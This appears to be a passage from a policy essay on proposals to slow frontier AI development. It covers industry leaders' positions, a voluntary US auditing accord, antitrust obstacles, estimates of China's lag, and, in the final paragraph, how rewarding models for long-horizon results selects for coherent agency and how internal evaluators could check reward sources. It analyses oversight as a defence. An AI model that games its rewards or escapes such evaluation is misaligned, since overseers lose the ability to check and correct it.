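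OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered on the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to raise the limit as safety methods improve. They did not explain what role the government should play or what would happen to a firm that broke the rules. As it stands, the proposal would leave each firm in the example above with the same reason to defect.

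Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. His example shows that a firm will sometimes delay a model on its own, but not that it would accept a restriction that kept driving customers away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposes a slowdown, though Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models.

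President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and no US law yet limits how long agents may work alone. His administration has relied on a voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The accord may make firms' actions easier to see, but the agreed steps concern controls, not the pace of development.

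Firms that tried to agree on a slower pace without a law might also break competition rules, because an agreement between rivals to produce less can be an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Others worry that large developers want rules that would burden smaller competitors, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of this. Amodei says the rules should apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but leaves regulators to define that threshold.

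A national law would not bind foreign rivals. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects that the United States would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limited computing power or automated research. Longer safety testing before release might not reduce the lead at all. These estimates are uncertain, but they weaken the common claim that a country that slows down alone must lose.

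Slower development would not by itself weaken selection for coherent agency. A developer that waits 90 days between models can still reward each one for pursuing results over thousands of steps. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies may be more useful for weakening that selection, because an evaluator with an employee's access could check where a model's rewards come from.
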